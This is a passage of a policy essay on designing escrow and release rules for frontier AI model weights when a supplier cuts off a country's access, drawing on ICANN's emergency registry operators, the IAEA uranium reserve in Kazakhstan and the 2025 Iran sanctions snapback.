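Prost advises choosing custodians who have no interest in the estate and, for large estates, requiring several of them to confirm the death. For model weights, the first condition would rule out the supplier's competitors, cloud companies that hope to host the released model, and the beneficiary's close allies.

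The reference design already requires four of the seven custodians to act, but a successful jamming attack could convince all seven that service had stopped. A separate group of three people could check whether someone had deliberately cut off the beneficiary, using evidence from outside the jammed networks, such as interviews and documents. The custodians would release the key only if at least two of the three confirmed this.

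Suppose each of the three has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming a cutoff, and that their mistakes are independent. Even if an attacker fooled all seven custodians, the chance that two or more of the three were also wrong would be only about 0.7%. But if each of the three also had a 20% chance of being unreachable or refusing to act after a real cutoff, the chance of a missed release would rise from 3.3% to about 13%.

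Regular practice could reduce that drawback. In Prost's revision, custodians prove once a year that they can still read their discs, and heirs can rehearse a claim with a small sum while the owner is alive. Custodians of weights could rehearse by unlocking a harmless file with a separate key. This would reveal lost shares and unreachable people, but not whether custodians would act under political pressure.

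Letting an unconfirmed alarm lapse may also suit inheritance better than AI access. In inheritance, the rule protects a living owner who may be unable to respond to a false alarm. After an AI cutoff, it protects the supplier that stopped the service, which could hide evidence or pressure the confirmers until the alarm expired. The agreement could let the beneficiary renew its claim without a new stake while the service remained down. After a second, longer period, it could also require the supplier to prove that a technical fault was still responsible.

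## Two reserves that open when supply fails: domain registries and nuclear fuel

Prost's confirmation step for wills is only a proposal, but two reserves in other fields already have contracts and staff to replace a failed supplier. One protects internet domains by letting a stand-in take over after a measured amount of downtime. The other holds uranium for power stations and opens if an official decides that a country's ordinary supply has broken down. Neither is a dead-man switch, because neither is triggered by a missing heartbeat signal, but both need a rule for deciding when a supplier has failed and whether the reason matters.

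### Stand-ins for failed domain operators

Every internet address ends in a top-level domain such as .com or .wed. A company called the registry operator keeps the master list of names under each ending, and if its systems fail, websites and email addresses with that ending can stop working. ICANN, a California nonprofit, signs contracts with the operators of generic endings, which don't belong to a country. It introduced stand-in operators for emergencies when it opened the market to hundreds of new operators, according to its *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)*.

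CIRA in Canada, CNNIC in China and Nominet in the United Kingdom have agreed to stand in for a registry operator that fails. They would keep running only the five critical functions listed in ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator*, so a customer who also bought web hosting from the failed operator would lose it. Every registry operator has to deposit copies of its registration data in escrow, which gives the stand-in a list of names to work from.

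ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026), the contract for new domains that its board approved in March, sets an emergency threshold for each registry function. ICANN contacts the operator at 10% of that threshold.

| Function | What it does | First contact, downtime in a week | Emergency threshold, downtime in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | Tells computers where to find each name | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
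| DNSSEC | Signs those answers so that others can detect forgeries | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
| EPP | Lets retailers register and renew names | 144 minutes | 24 hours |
| RDAP | Shows the registration details of a name | 144 minutes | 24 hours |
| Data escrow | Keeps the spare copy of the registration data | – | Any event that entitles ICANN to the copy |

Because ICANN adds up the downtime over a week, an operator can't reset the total by restoring service for an hour. Planned maintenance counts as downtime too. The contract also sets stricter monthly targets, such as no DNS downtime, but missing one is an ordinary breach and doesn't bring in a stand-in operator.

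### How ICANN measures downtime

ICANN uses probes, which are computers in many places that send test requests. Every minute, each DNS probe queries all the public addresses of the domain's servers. A wrong answer, an invalid signature or a reply that takes more than five times the permitted time counts as no answer. ICANN counts the service as down when at least 51% of the probes find it down.

A DNS measurement is valid only if at least 20 probes are working. The minimum is 10 for RDAP and 5 for EPP, which the probes test every five minutes. ICANN promises to make reasonable efforts to put probes in well-connected data centres in each of its geographic regions, with the EPP probes close to where retailers connect.

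If too few probes are working, ICANN discards the measurement and records no fault. Custodians of model weights could copy this rule. In the AWS outage of October 2025, test programs running in the failed region could have reported a working model as down. Under ICANN's rule, test programs that had stopped would not have counted against the supplier. But the agreement would need to limit how long measurements could stay inconclusive, because a government that wanted to keep the weights locked could disable the test programs.

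The operator must also treat the probes like any other user, but only the contract requires this. ICANN tests EPP through its own retailer account, which has a publicly known number, so an operator could easily recognise it and give it better service. An operator has little reason to cheat, since its real customers would complain, but a supplier under government orders to hide a cutoff would have a strong reason to.

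### The threshold permits a transfer but does not force one

When ICANN contacts an operator, it sends evidence of the failed tests, and the two sides look for the fault together. The contract recognizes that the fault may be in ICANN's monitoring, and contact does not imply that the operator has failed. An AI agreement with a 24-hour timeout could similarly require a telephone call after 2.4 hours, which would cost almost nothing.

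If downtime reaches the threshold, the contract says ICANN "may" appoint a stand-in. It can also do so at the operator's request, or when it decides to move the domain after the contract ends. If the domain has no outside customers, ICANN can instead temporarily remove it from the internet's central directory. Law Insider's *Heightened Alert State*, a contract clause about the programme, states that its list of conditions for appointing a stand-in is not exhaustive. So a person at ICANN makes the final decision, and the downtime measurements only make it easy to justify.

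Whether an outage counts can also depend on its cause. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2025), a December draft of the same contract, excuses outages due to an "extraordinary event beyond the control of the Registry Operator". This is reasonable for an earthquake, but in an AI agreement the same words would let a supplier argue that a government order was beyond its control, and the switch would then not release the weights in the situation it was built for.

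### Seven domains, most of them tiny

At least seven domains have entered the programme. On 8 December 2017, ICANN (2017) announced Nominet as the stand-in operator for .wed, a domain for wedding websites. Murphy (2017), in *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?*, reported that the operator's contract with CoCCA, the New Zealand company that ran its technical systems, had expired about a week earlier. The move to Nominet was "controlled", which suggests that ICANN did not wait for a long outage. Murphy called .wed the first domain in the programme that was not a company's brand, so a brand domain may have entered earlier, but ICANN (2023) counted only two activations up to December 2023. The other was .desi, which Nominet also took over.

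In July 2024, ICANN appointed Nominet to run .nowruz. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN takes over gTLD after Whois failures*, the domain had missed the threshold for Whois, the older name for the service that shows registration details. It had barely a dozen registered names. The company that had been running .nowruz also ran four other domains, and ICANN at first saw no need for a stand-in for those because they had no outside customers. About a week later it put those four into the programme too, presumably as a step towards ending the company's contracts, according to Murphy (2024) in *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*. ICANN's change of mind shows how much the rule leaves to its judgement.

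Leaving aside .desi, none of these six failures seems to have begun with a broken machine. In each case CoCCA had stopped serving the operator, in 2017 because a contract had run out and in 2024 apparently because of unpaid bills. ICANN needed only the Whois measurements to justify taking over .nowruz. If its rule had required it to find out who was at fault, ICANN might have had to settle a dispute between two companies before it could help anyone.

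The record is weak evidence about larger or contested failures, because no stand-in is known to have taken over a domain with millions of names or one whose operator fought the transfer. Nominet reported that .nowruz was the first domain to keep its DNSSEC signatures intact through the move, and credited close work with the outgoing provider. An AI supplier might not cooperate in this way during a political cutoff.

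### Why ICANN need not prove the cause

Taking over a domain by mistake does limited harm. People who registered names keep them, and their websites stay online. The operator can return once it shows ICANN that it can run the domain again, although it must pay the stand-in's reasonable costs. The stand-in sees the same customer data the operator did, which is a privacy risk, but it gains no valuable secret that it could use after the transfer ends.

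ICANN can take the temporary step quickly and without a finding of fault, but it needs more proof to end an operator's contract permanently. It must give at least 30 days' notice, and the operator can demand mediation and then arbitration before the termination takes effect. In arbitration, ICANN must show that its grounds are more likely than not to be true.

A temporary transfer can last for years. ICANN aims to resolve each emergency within 12 months, but IANA, which maintains the central directory of domains, still listed Nominet's servers in its *Delegation Record for .WED* in January 2025, more than seven years after the transfer. By December 2023, one of the two activations had drawn on money the operator had set aside in advance, and the other on ICANN's own budget, because the six years of cover had run out. The 2026 contract no longer requires operators to set that money aside.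 A stand-in for a frontier AI model would need far more computing power than one for a few small domains, so an access agreement would have to settle who pays and for how long.

ICANN can also move a domain without the operator's help, because it controls the central directory entries that direct users to the domain's servers. No organisation has that power over AI suppliers, so if a supplier switches off its model, nobody else can direct its customers to a working copy unless the supplier has already deposited one.

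### ICANN's thresholds applied to an AI service

A four-hour weekly limit would be too short for AI. DeepSeek's chatbot was down for more than seven hours in March 2026, so under that limit a stand-in could have replaced it because of an ordinary fault. In the earlier example of a service with 20 outages a year, averaging three hours each, about five a year would last longer than four hours. A single technical failure would reach a 24-hour limit only about once every 37 years, even counting the rare long failures.

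Under the 51% rule, most of OpenAI's partial outage in June 2025 would not have counted as downtime. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed. If 20 probes had each sent one request, each with an independent 35% chance of failing, at least 11 requests would have failed only about 5% of the time.

Probes testing Fable 5 in June 2026 would have recorded an outage exceeding the four-hour limit before dawn on 13 June and the 24-hour limit by the following midnight. If Anthropic had blocked a single country instead of everyone, and two of 20 probes had been there, the other 18 would have reported normal service. ICANN's system isn't meant to detect a block in one country. Under its contract, ICANN isn't liable if a government blocks a domain within its own territory. An AI agreement would therefore still need tests run through the accounts it protects.

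### Ninety tonnes of uranium in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of fuel for most nuclear power stations. It stores 90 tonnes at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, this is enough for one full load of a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three partial reloads. About 440 reactors were operating worldwide in 2021, so the reserve could help one country whose fuel supply fails, but not a whole region.

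The IAEA's board approved the reserve in 2010, and the last uranium arrived in December 2019. In between, the agency had to negotiate with Kazakhstan and the plant, design a storage building, sign transit agreements with China and Russia, and buy the uranium from two companies. Donors pledged $150 million for setup and running costs until 2036. Nine years of preparation would be too long for any one AI model, so custodians and host countries would need standing agreements that automatically covered each new deposit.

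Under the rules that the IAEA publishes, a country can buy from the reserve if it meets all of these conditions:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to one of its power stations.
- It cannot get uranium on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest annual findings conclude that the country has not diverted declared nuclear material.
- The IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, is not considering any problem with inspections there.
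- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that it uses nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the agreement will cover the uranium it buys.

The Director General decides whether a request meets these conditions. IAEA (2017) says that the board "will be kept informed throughout the process", so the board does not appear to vote on each sale. The country must then pay the full cost of restocking the reserve before the uranium leaves the plant. It can use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on.

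### What the Director General has to judge

Because the rules require "exceptional circumstances", the Director General must look at why the supply stopped. A customer that had refused a price increase would probably not qualify. But the rules don't limit the reserve to political cutoffs and could also cover a disaster at an enrichment plant, so the Director General may not have to prove that a foreign government acted deliberately. The reference design for weights requires custodians to prove this, so their job is harder than the Director General's.

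The requirement to try every other source is the strictest part of the test. It helps keep the reserve a last resort that doesn't distort the commercial market, which the IAEA calls a key principle. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the deposit would rarely open. In June 2026, a European government without Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's older models, rent a model from OpenAI or download a Chinese one. Any of these might have been adequate for a hospital but not for a team looking for flaws in government software, so the agreement would have to name the tasks that a substitute must be able to do.

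Three of the five conditions concern the buyer's own conduct, and the Director General can check them against existing records. The annual findings are ready before any emergency starts. Custodians could prepare similarly by inspecting the beneficiary's data centre every year and certifying that it could protect the weights. Otherwise, they would have to start a security review during a cutoff, when the supplier would have a strong incentive to prolong it.

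The board condition could give other governments a way to interfere. A state with a seat on the board might raise a question about inspections in the country that needed fuel, and on a literal reading the reserve would stay closed while the board considered it. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this. Custodians could reduce the same risk by ignoring complaints about the beneficiary made after the cutoff began, unless strong evidence supports them.

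Uranium is also easier to control after a sale than model weights are after release. Nobody can copy it, and inspectors can measure how much is left and where it is. A country that obtained it by exaggerating its difficulties would have paid to refill the reserve and would hold one reactor's worth of material under inspection. The IAEA still judges each request before supplying any uranium, and there is a stronger case for requiring that kind of review before weights are released.

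### Consent from the supplier's government

Countries that export nuclear material often attach conditions to it, including a right to approve later transfers. IAEA staff recognised early on that the reserve would not be credible if each sale needed this approval. Their principle was that a sale should not require the supplier state's consent as long as it meets the board's approved criteria (Arms Control Association, 2015).

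American law would not give a deposit of weights this freedom, since the June 2026 letter to Anthropic also covered re-exports. The uranium reserve supports the case for getting advance approval from the supplier's government. It also shows that exporting states can accept such terms for a sensitive technology, although they probably consider low-enriched uranium less sensitive than their best AI model.

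Owning the uranium doesn't remove the need to ship it through other countries. The first shipment travelled from France through Russia and took more than four weeks to reach the plant. Uranium leaving Kazakhstan would start its journey by train, and the IAEA has transit agreements only with Russia and China. If either government were behind the cutoff, the buyer would have to rely on the other. An encrypted file avoids this problem because the beneficiary can already hold a copy and needs only the key.

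Russia maintains a separate reserve of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, in Siberia, with the IAEA's approval. Unlike the reserve in Kazakhstan, this one is held by the supplier state itself. A country that had lost its supply from western Europe might find it useful, but a country in a dispute with Russia would depend on Russia honouring its guarantee. Leaving model weights with a US government agency as protection against a US cutoff would have the same weakness. Britain's own guarantee covers enrichment services and has no stockpile behind it.

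### A reserve that nobody has used

No country appears to have drawn on the reserve in Kazakhstan. The plant that stores it says nobody has requested uranium since it opened on 10 December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Jawerth describes Angarsk as a guaranteed reserve and mentions no delivery from it, which is only weak evidence that none has taken place.

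A reserve could be having its intended effect even if no country has used it. An exporter gains less from cutting off a customer that can get fuel elsewhere, and a country that trusts the reserve has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for weapons. But the reserve would also have gone unused if it had no effect because the commercial market supplied everyone, or if countries in difficulty expected to fail its conditions and never applied. Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which a country needed fuel and could not buy it.

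The lack of requests also leaves the procedure untested. Nobody knows how long the Director General would take, how many sellers would have to refuse a country before it counted as unable to buy, or how the agency would respond if a powerful member objected. ICANN's stand-ins have been used, and the contract provides for a test of each one at least once a year, according to ICANN's *SSR2 Implementation Documentation*. A deposit of weights might also go unused for years, so the custodians' rehearsals should cover the decision as well as the unlocking. An organiser could give them mock evidence of a cutoff, some of it false within the exercise, and a deadline for deciding.

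### Fuel lasts for months and an AI service does not

Operators usually refuel a reactor only every year or two, so if a delivery fails to arrive, the country may have months before the power station has to shut down. The Director General can use that time to study the request, and uranium that takes four weeks to ship may still arrive before anyone loses electricity.

An AI service has no equivalent of the fuel already in a reactor's core, which keeps the plant running after deliveries stop. If the custodians took months to reach a judgement, the deposited model would lose most of its lead, as it would in a slow escrow dispute. A country can gain some time by keeping an older or open model ready on its own machines, so that essential offices could keep running while the custodians investigated.

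ICANN's measurements would take hours, while such a judgement might take months, and a supplier would find it hard to dispute results from 20 independent probes. But the measurements, like a missing heartbeat, would not show why the service had stopped. A judge with enough evidence could find out, but others could mislead, pressure or delay the judge.

An access agreement could follow ICANN's contract and tie the measured trigger to a step that the custodians can undo. After 24 hours of downtime in a week, whatever the cause, they would start sealed hosting of the deposited model in a third country and let its licence lapse if the service returned. They would release the weights only after a judgement that someone had deliberately ended the country's access and was unlikely to restore it.

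Because the beneficiary would already have service, the judge could take the full 31 days from the earlier example, or longer, without much harm to the country. The supplier would also gain less by delaying the case. The arrangement depends on a host country that has the machines ready and is free to ignore an order from the supplier's government. Without such a host, the beneficiary has to go without the model while it waits for the judgement.

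## The Iran sanctions snapback and the question of a human stop

Governments can delay or block a body that has to rule on a violation. In the UN Security Council, Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions on Iran, however clearly Iran had broken its promises. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this problem by making the old UN sanctions return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them off.

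The snapback clock ran out in September 2025. Because a complaint started it, the snapback resembles a switch that requires the beneficiary to claim that service has been cut off. After the complaint, it worked like any dead-man switch, since sanctions would return unless somebody acted to prevent it.

### How the clock reversed the veto

Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions that the Council had imposed between 2006 and 2010. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. The text, in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), sets out the clock as follows:

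1. A participating state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. Any Council member can submit a draft resolution to continue the relief. If nobody does so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the draft fails, the old sanctions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.
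5. If the complaining state reports before then that the issue is resolved, the relief continues.

A Council resolution needs at least nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. A veto usually protects an accused country by blocking new sanctions. Under snapback, the Council would be voting on whether to continue sanctions relief, so a single veto would bring the sanctions back even if the other 14 members wanted the relief to continue. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a reverse veto. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to keep the sanctions from returning. Britain and France could each file a complaint and then veto the relief, so either could restore the sanctions alone.

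### The votes of September 2025

The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits about a year later. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council. Their notice, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025* (2025), cites inspectors' reports that Iran had 8,413 kg of enriched uranium, against a limit of 300 kg. Iran had enriched some of it to 60%, against a limit of 3.67%.

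The three countries also faced a deadline, because the power to restore sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. A notice sent much after the middle of September would have come too late. On the day of the notice, Russia and China put forward a draft to extend the resolution by six months, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency in September, proposed the draft to continue the relief. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed without any veto. The Council therefore never tested the case in which 14 members want to continue the relief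 and one vetoes it.

A week later, the extension proposed by Russia and China failed by the same margin. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025), Russia's representative then told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." In the European and American view, the sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT).

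### Whether the complaint was valid

Iran, Russia and China argued that the clock had never started, mainly because the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure. As Sedehi describes it, a complaint goes first to a Joint Commission of the parties for 15 days and then to their foreign ministers for another 15. An advisory board can then take 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, which the commission has five days to consider. An unresolved complaint could go to the Council only after these 50 days. A statement in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 29 August 2025* (2025) called a complaint that bypassed this procedure a violation of Resolution 2231 in its own right.

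China, Iran and Russia also accused the Europeans of breaking the deal first, by going along with American sanctions on Iran and keeping some of their own. They wrote in their *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (2025) that a party in breach lacks the standing to use the deal's penalties. Iran also accused the Europeans of bad faith because they went ahead with the snapback even though Iran had signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA on 9 September.

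Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been a serious breach. The Europeans also claimed to have used the dispute procedure. According to their notice, they referred Iran's breaches to the Joint Commission on 14 January 2020, the parties agreed to allow more time, and the commission met on 26 February. Russia maintains that the commission never met to consider that complaint. The notice cites the chair's public statement about the February meeting, so the two sides seem to disagree about whether that meeting counted as a step in the formal procedure.

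The resolution's wording favours the Europeans, since it mentions only what the complaining state believes. But the resolution includes the deal as an annex, so it is reasonable to read the two together. Sedehi points out that when Iran earlier tried to excuse its reduced compliance, the Europeans rejected the excuse because Iran had not exhausted the dispute procedure. He considers the argument about the Europeans' own conduct less secure, because the International Court of Justice has generally been cautious about such claims.

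The votes did not resolve any of this, because the Council was voting on whether to continue sanctions relief. The rule specified what would follow a valid complaint but did not name anyone to decide whether a complaint was valid.

By late August it was also too late to remove the doubt by restarting the process. A new dispute lasting 50 days, followed by the 30-day clock, would have ended on 16 November, four weeks after the resolution expired. An agreement on model weights could prevent this by staying in force until the custodians have decided every claim made before its expiry date.

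A supplier could raise the same objections to a beneficiary's claim, arguing that the beneficiary had skipped a required mediation or broken the agreement first. Under Forethought's treaty sketch, for example, a country loses its good standing if it trains a model above a set size without permission. If the supplier stopped serving a country for this reason, the two would disagree over whether it was a cutoff or the agreed penalty.

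The agreement should therefore list what makes a claim valid and name an arbitrator to check each claim against the list within, say, three days. After that, the supplier could dispute only whether service had stopped and why. The supplier would also need a ruling that a breach had happened before suspending a country for it, because otherwise it could cut the country off and look for a breach afterwards.

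### Sanctions in force but poorly enforced

The reversed veto applied to restoring the sanctions but not to enforcing them. The sanctions committee decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block any decision, including the agenda for a meeting. When the committee's website listed the sanctions as restored, Russia asked the UN to remove the notice.

A year after the snapback, the committee had no chair and could not work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). China and Russia had rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September 2026, 11 Security Council members supported a resolution to extend the panel's mandate, but China and Russia vetoed it. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. Western governments could set up their own monitoring team, as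 they did for North Korea, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026).

Sanctions depend on many governments continuing to apply them, so a dispute about their validity weakens them. Releasing weights requires cooperation only once. Before the release, custodians who consider a claim void can withhold their shares. If three of the seven did so, the other four would all have to act, and the probability of that in the earlier example is about 41%. After the release, the beneficiary could run the model even if others still considered the claim void.

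The Council can also lift the sanctions again. On the day of the first vote, the American representative said that their return did not rule out "later removal through diplomacy". Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto, and would not repay Iran's losses in the meantime. But it is possible, whereas nobody can recall released weights. One state's belief that another has broken its word may therefore be enough to start a reversible penalty, but it is too little to justify a release.

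### Automatic penalties for a powerful state

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. One of their speculative answers is a penalty that takes effect automatically if credible evidence shows that the United States has struck first. They cite the snapback as a partial precedent and suggest, as a toy example, a switch that would cut power to important military data centres.

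They are unsure whether such a mechanism should include a way to stop it, like the Council's power to vote for continued relief. A state with overwhelming power might use the stop to escape the penalty. Without a stop, the mechanism could not adapt to unexpected events, which might lead to "disastrous false positives". They suggest that the penalty could lock assets for a fixed time instead of destroying them. They also note that the more damaging a penalty is, the more certain a state will want to be that its rivals cannot fake the trigger.

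Their escrow proposal has a related problem. If the United States got its deposit back on a set date, it could keep its promise until then and break it the next day. They therefore looked for a deposit that the country could leave in place indefinitely and still use. Their best candidate is American AI chips that sit abroad and that the United States uses remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

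A supplier could back an access agreement in the same way. If the supplier cut off the beneficiary, the host country would seize the chips and use them to run the deposited model for the beneficiary under sealed hosting. Destroying the chips would punish the supplier but leave the beneficiary without service. The host could also return seized chips after a mistake. But the supplier could weaken the guarantee by letting the chips abroad grow old while it installed new ones at home, so the agreement would need to set a minimum amount of computing power and update it every year.

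Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed a breach. A powerful state that wanted to take the deposit back by force would then have to attack its victim and the holder at the same time. Keeping copies of encrypted weights in several countries would give some of the same protection without destroying anything. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today. An access agreement would limit its sovereignty less, but would still require the United States to let a penalty proceed against an American company.

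### A stop held by the supplier

After a model's custodians find that service has ended, the agreement could still let a person or body stop them from handing over their shares. How believable the guarantee is depends on who holds that power.

The supplier knows most about its own faults, so a false release would be very unlikely if the supplier could stop one. But its government could order it to block the release in every real cutoff, so the guarantee would protect the customer little more than the original promise did. Even ordinary software escrow offers more protection, because a supplier's objection there leads to arbitration.

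A limited human stop might be acceptable. The supplier could have one seven-day pause each year, which nobody could extend. This would help engineers who were close to repairing a serious fault, and a government that forced the supplier to use the pause would gain only a week.

### A stop held by the beneficiary

Under Resolution 2231, the complaining state could stop the snapback by reporting the issue resolved, and the sanctions relief would continue. Giving the beneficiary a similar right to stop a weight release would not weaken the guarantee, because the supplier's government could not use that right to block the release. It would also prevent many false releases. If a fault had blocked the heartbeats while the service was running, an honest beneficiary could report within minutes that the service was still up. The right would not protect against a staged outage, because a dishonest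 beneficiary would stay silent.

The beneficiary could also use a pending claim to bargain. During the 30-day snapback period in 2025, the Europeans offered to extend sanctions relief if Iran cooperated with inspectors, dealt with its stock of enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. France's representative made clear that these had to include talks with the United States. A country waiting for a frontier model could similarly demand lower prices as well as restored service. To prevent this, the claim should lapse once the custodians confirm that full service has returned, even if the beneficiary has not withdrawn it.

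If several countries share a guarantee, the agreement has to specify which of them must withdraw their notice to stop the process. Britain, France and Germany sent one letter but each acted "individually in our national capacity", so presumably all three would have had to withdraw to stop the snapback. Under an agreement to release model weights, a country that had got its service back could not withdraw notice on behalf of another that was still cut off.

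### A neutral panel

A panel of independent experts could examine the evidence and permanently stop a release if it found a technical fault. Like the officials who decide on uranium sales, the experts could consider why supply had stopped. The beneficiary would trust the panel only if the supplier's government could not influence it or prevent it from meeting. Two governments kept the UN experts on Iran, who were also supposed to be independent, from starting work.

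The agreement should therefore appoint the panel and several substitutes before the supplier deposits the weights. It also needs a rule for what happens if the panel is empty. Keeping the weights locked until the panel met would give the supplier's government a reason to block appointments, while releasing them would give the beneficiary the same reason. A fair rule would count against whichever side had blocked the appointments, and would let the custodians decide without the panel if neither had.

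### A majority with a pause that expires

A board could have the power to pause a release for 14 days, after which the process would resume unless a majority voted for another pause. Suppose the board has seven members, separate from the custodians. In a false alarm, each has a 20% chance of being unreachable or refusing to vote for a pause. In a real cutoff, the supplier's government has a 20% chance of pressuring each member into voting for one, and the others vote against. These chances are independent and invented for illustration.

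| Votes needed for a pause, out of 7 | Chance that the board fails to pause after a false alarm | Chance that the supplier's government obtains a pause in a real cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 79% | 0.001% |

The last row resembles the snapback, where a single permanent member could prevent the Council from stopping the penalty. That rule makes escape almost impossible, but it would also fail to stop most false alarms. The dilemma that Patell and Guest describe depends partly on how many votes a stop requires. In this example, a simple majority does reasonably well at both preventing escape and stopping false alarms. A government that obtained a pause improperly would gain only two weeks before it expired.

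The June 2026 shutdown shows why the board should be able to renew a pause. With a 24-hour timeout and three days of deliberation, the custodians would have released Fable 5 at the end of 16 June. A 14-day pause would have expired at midnight on 30 June, about half a day before the model came back. The government had lifted its controls that day, so the board would have had good reason to renew the pause.

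Unlimited renewals would let a government that controlled four members keep the weights locked forever. A limit of two pauses would cap the delay at 28 days. Custodians also need 31 days to tell a lasting cutoff from a temporary one, so the total would be at most 59 days, about half of the four months by which open models trail the best closed ones. The board should need new evidence to justify a pause if the 31-day wait had already covered the facts.

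Sealed hosting is reversible, so it could start automatically when a pause expired. If the next step were releasing the weights, the end of a pause should only return the decision to the custodians. Four of them would still have to find that the service had not come back.
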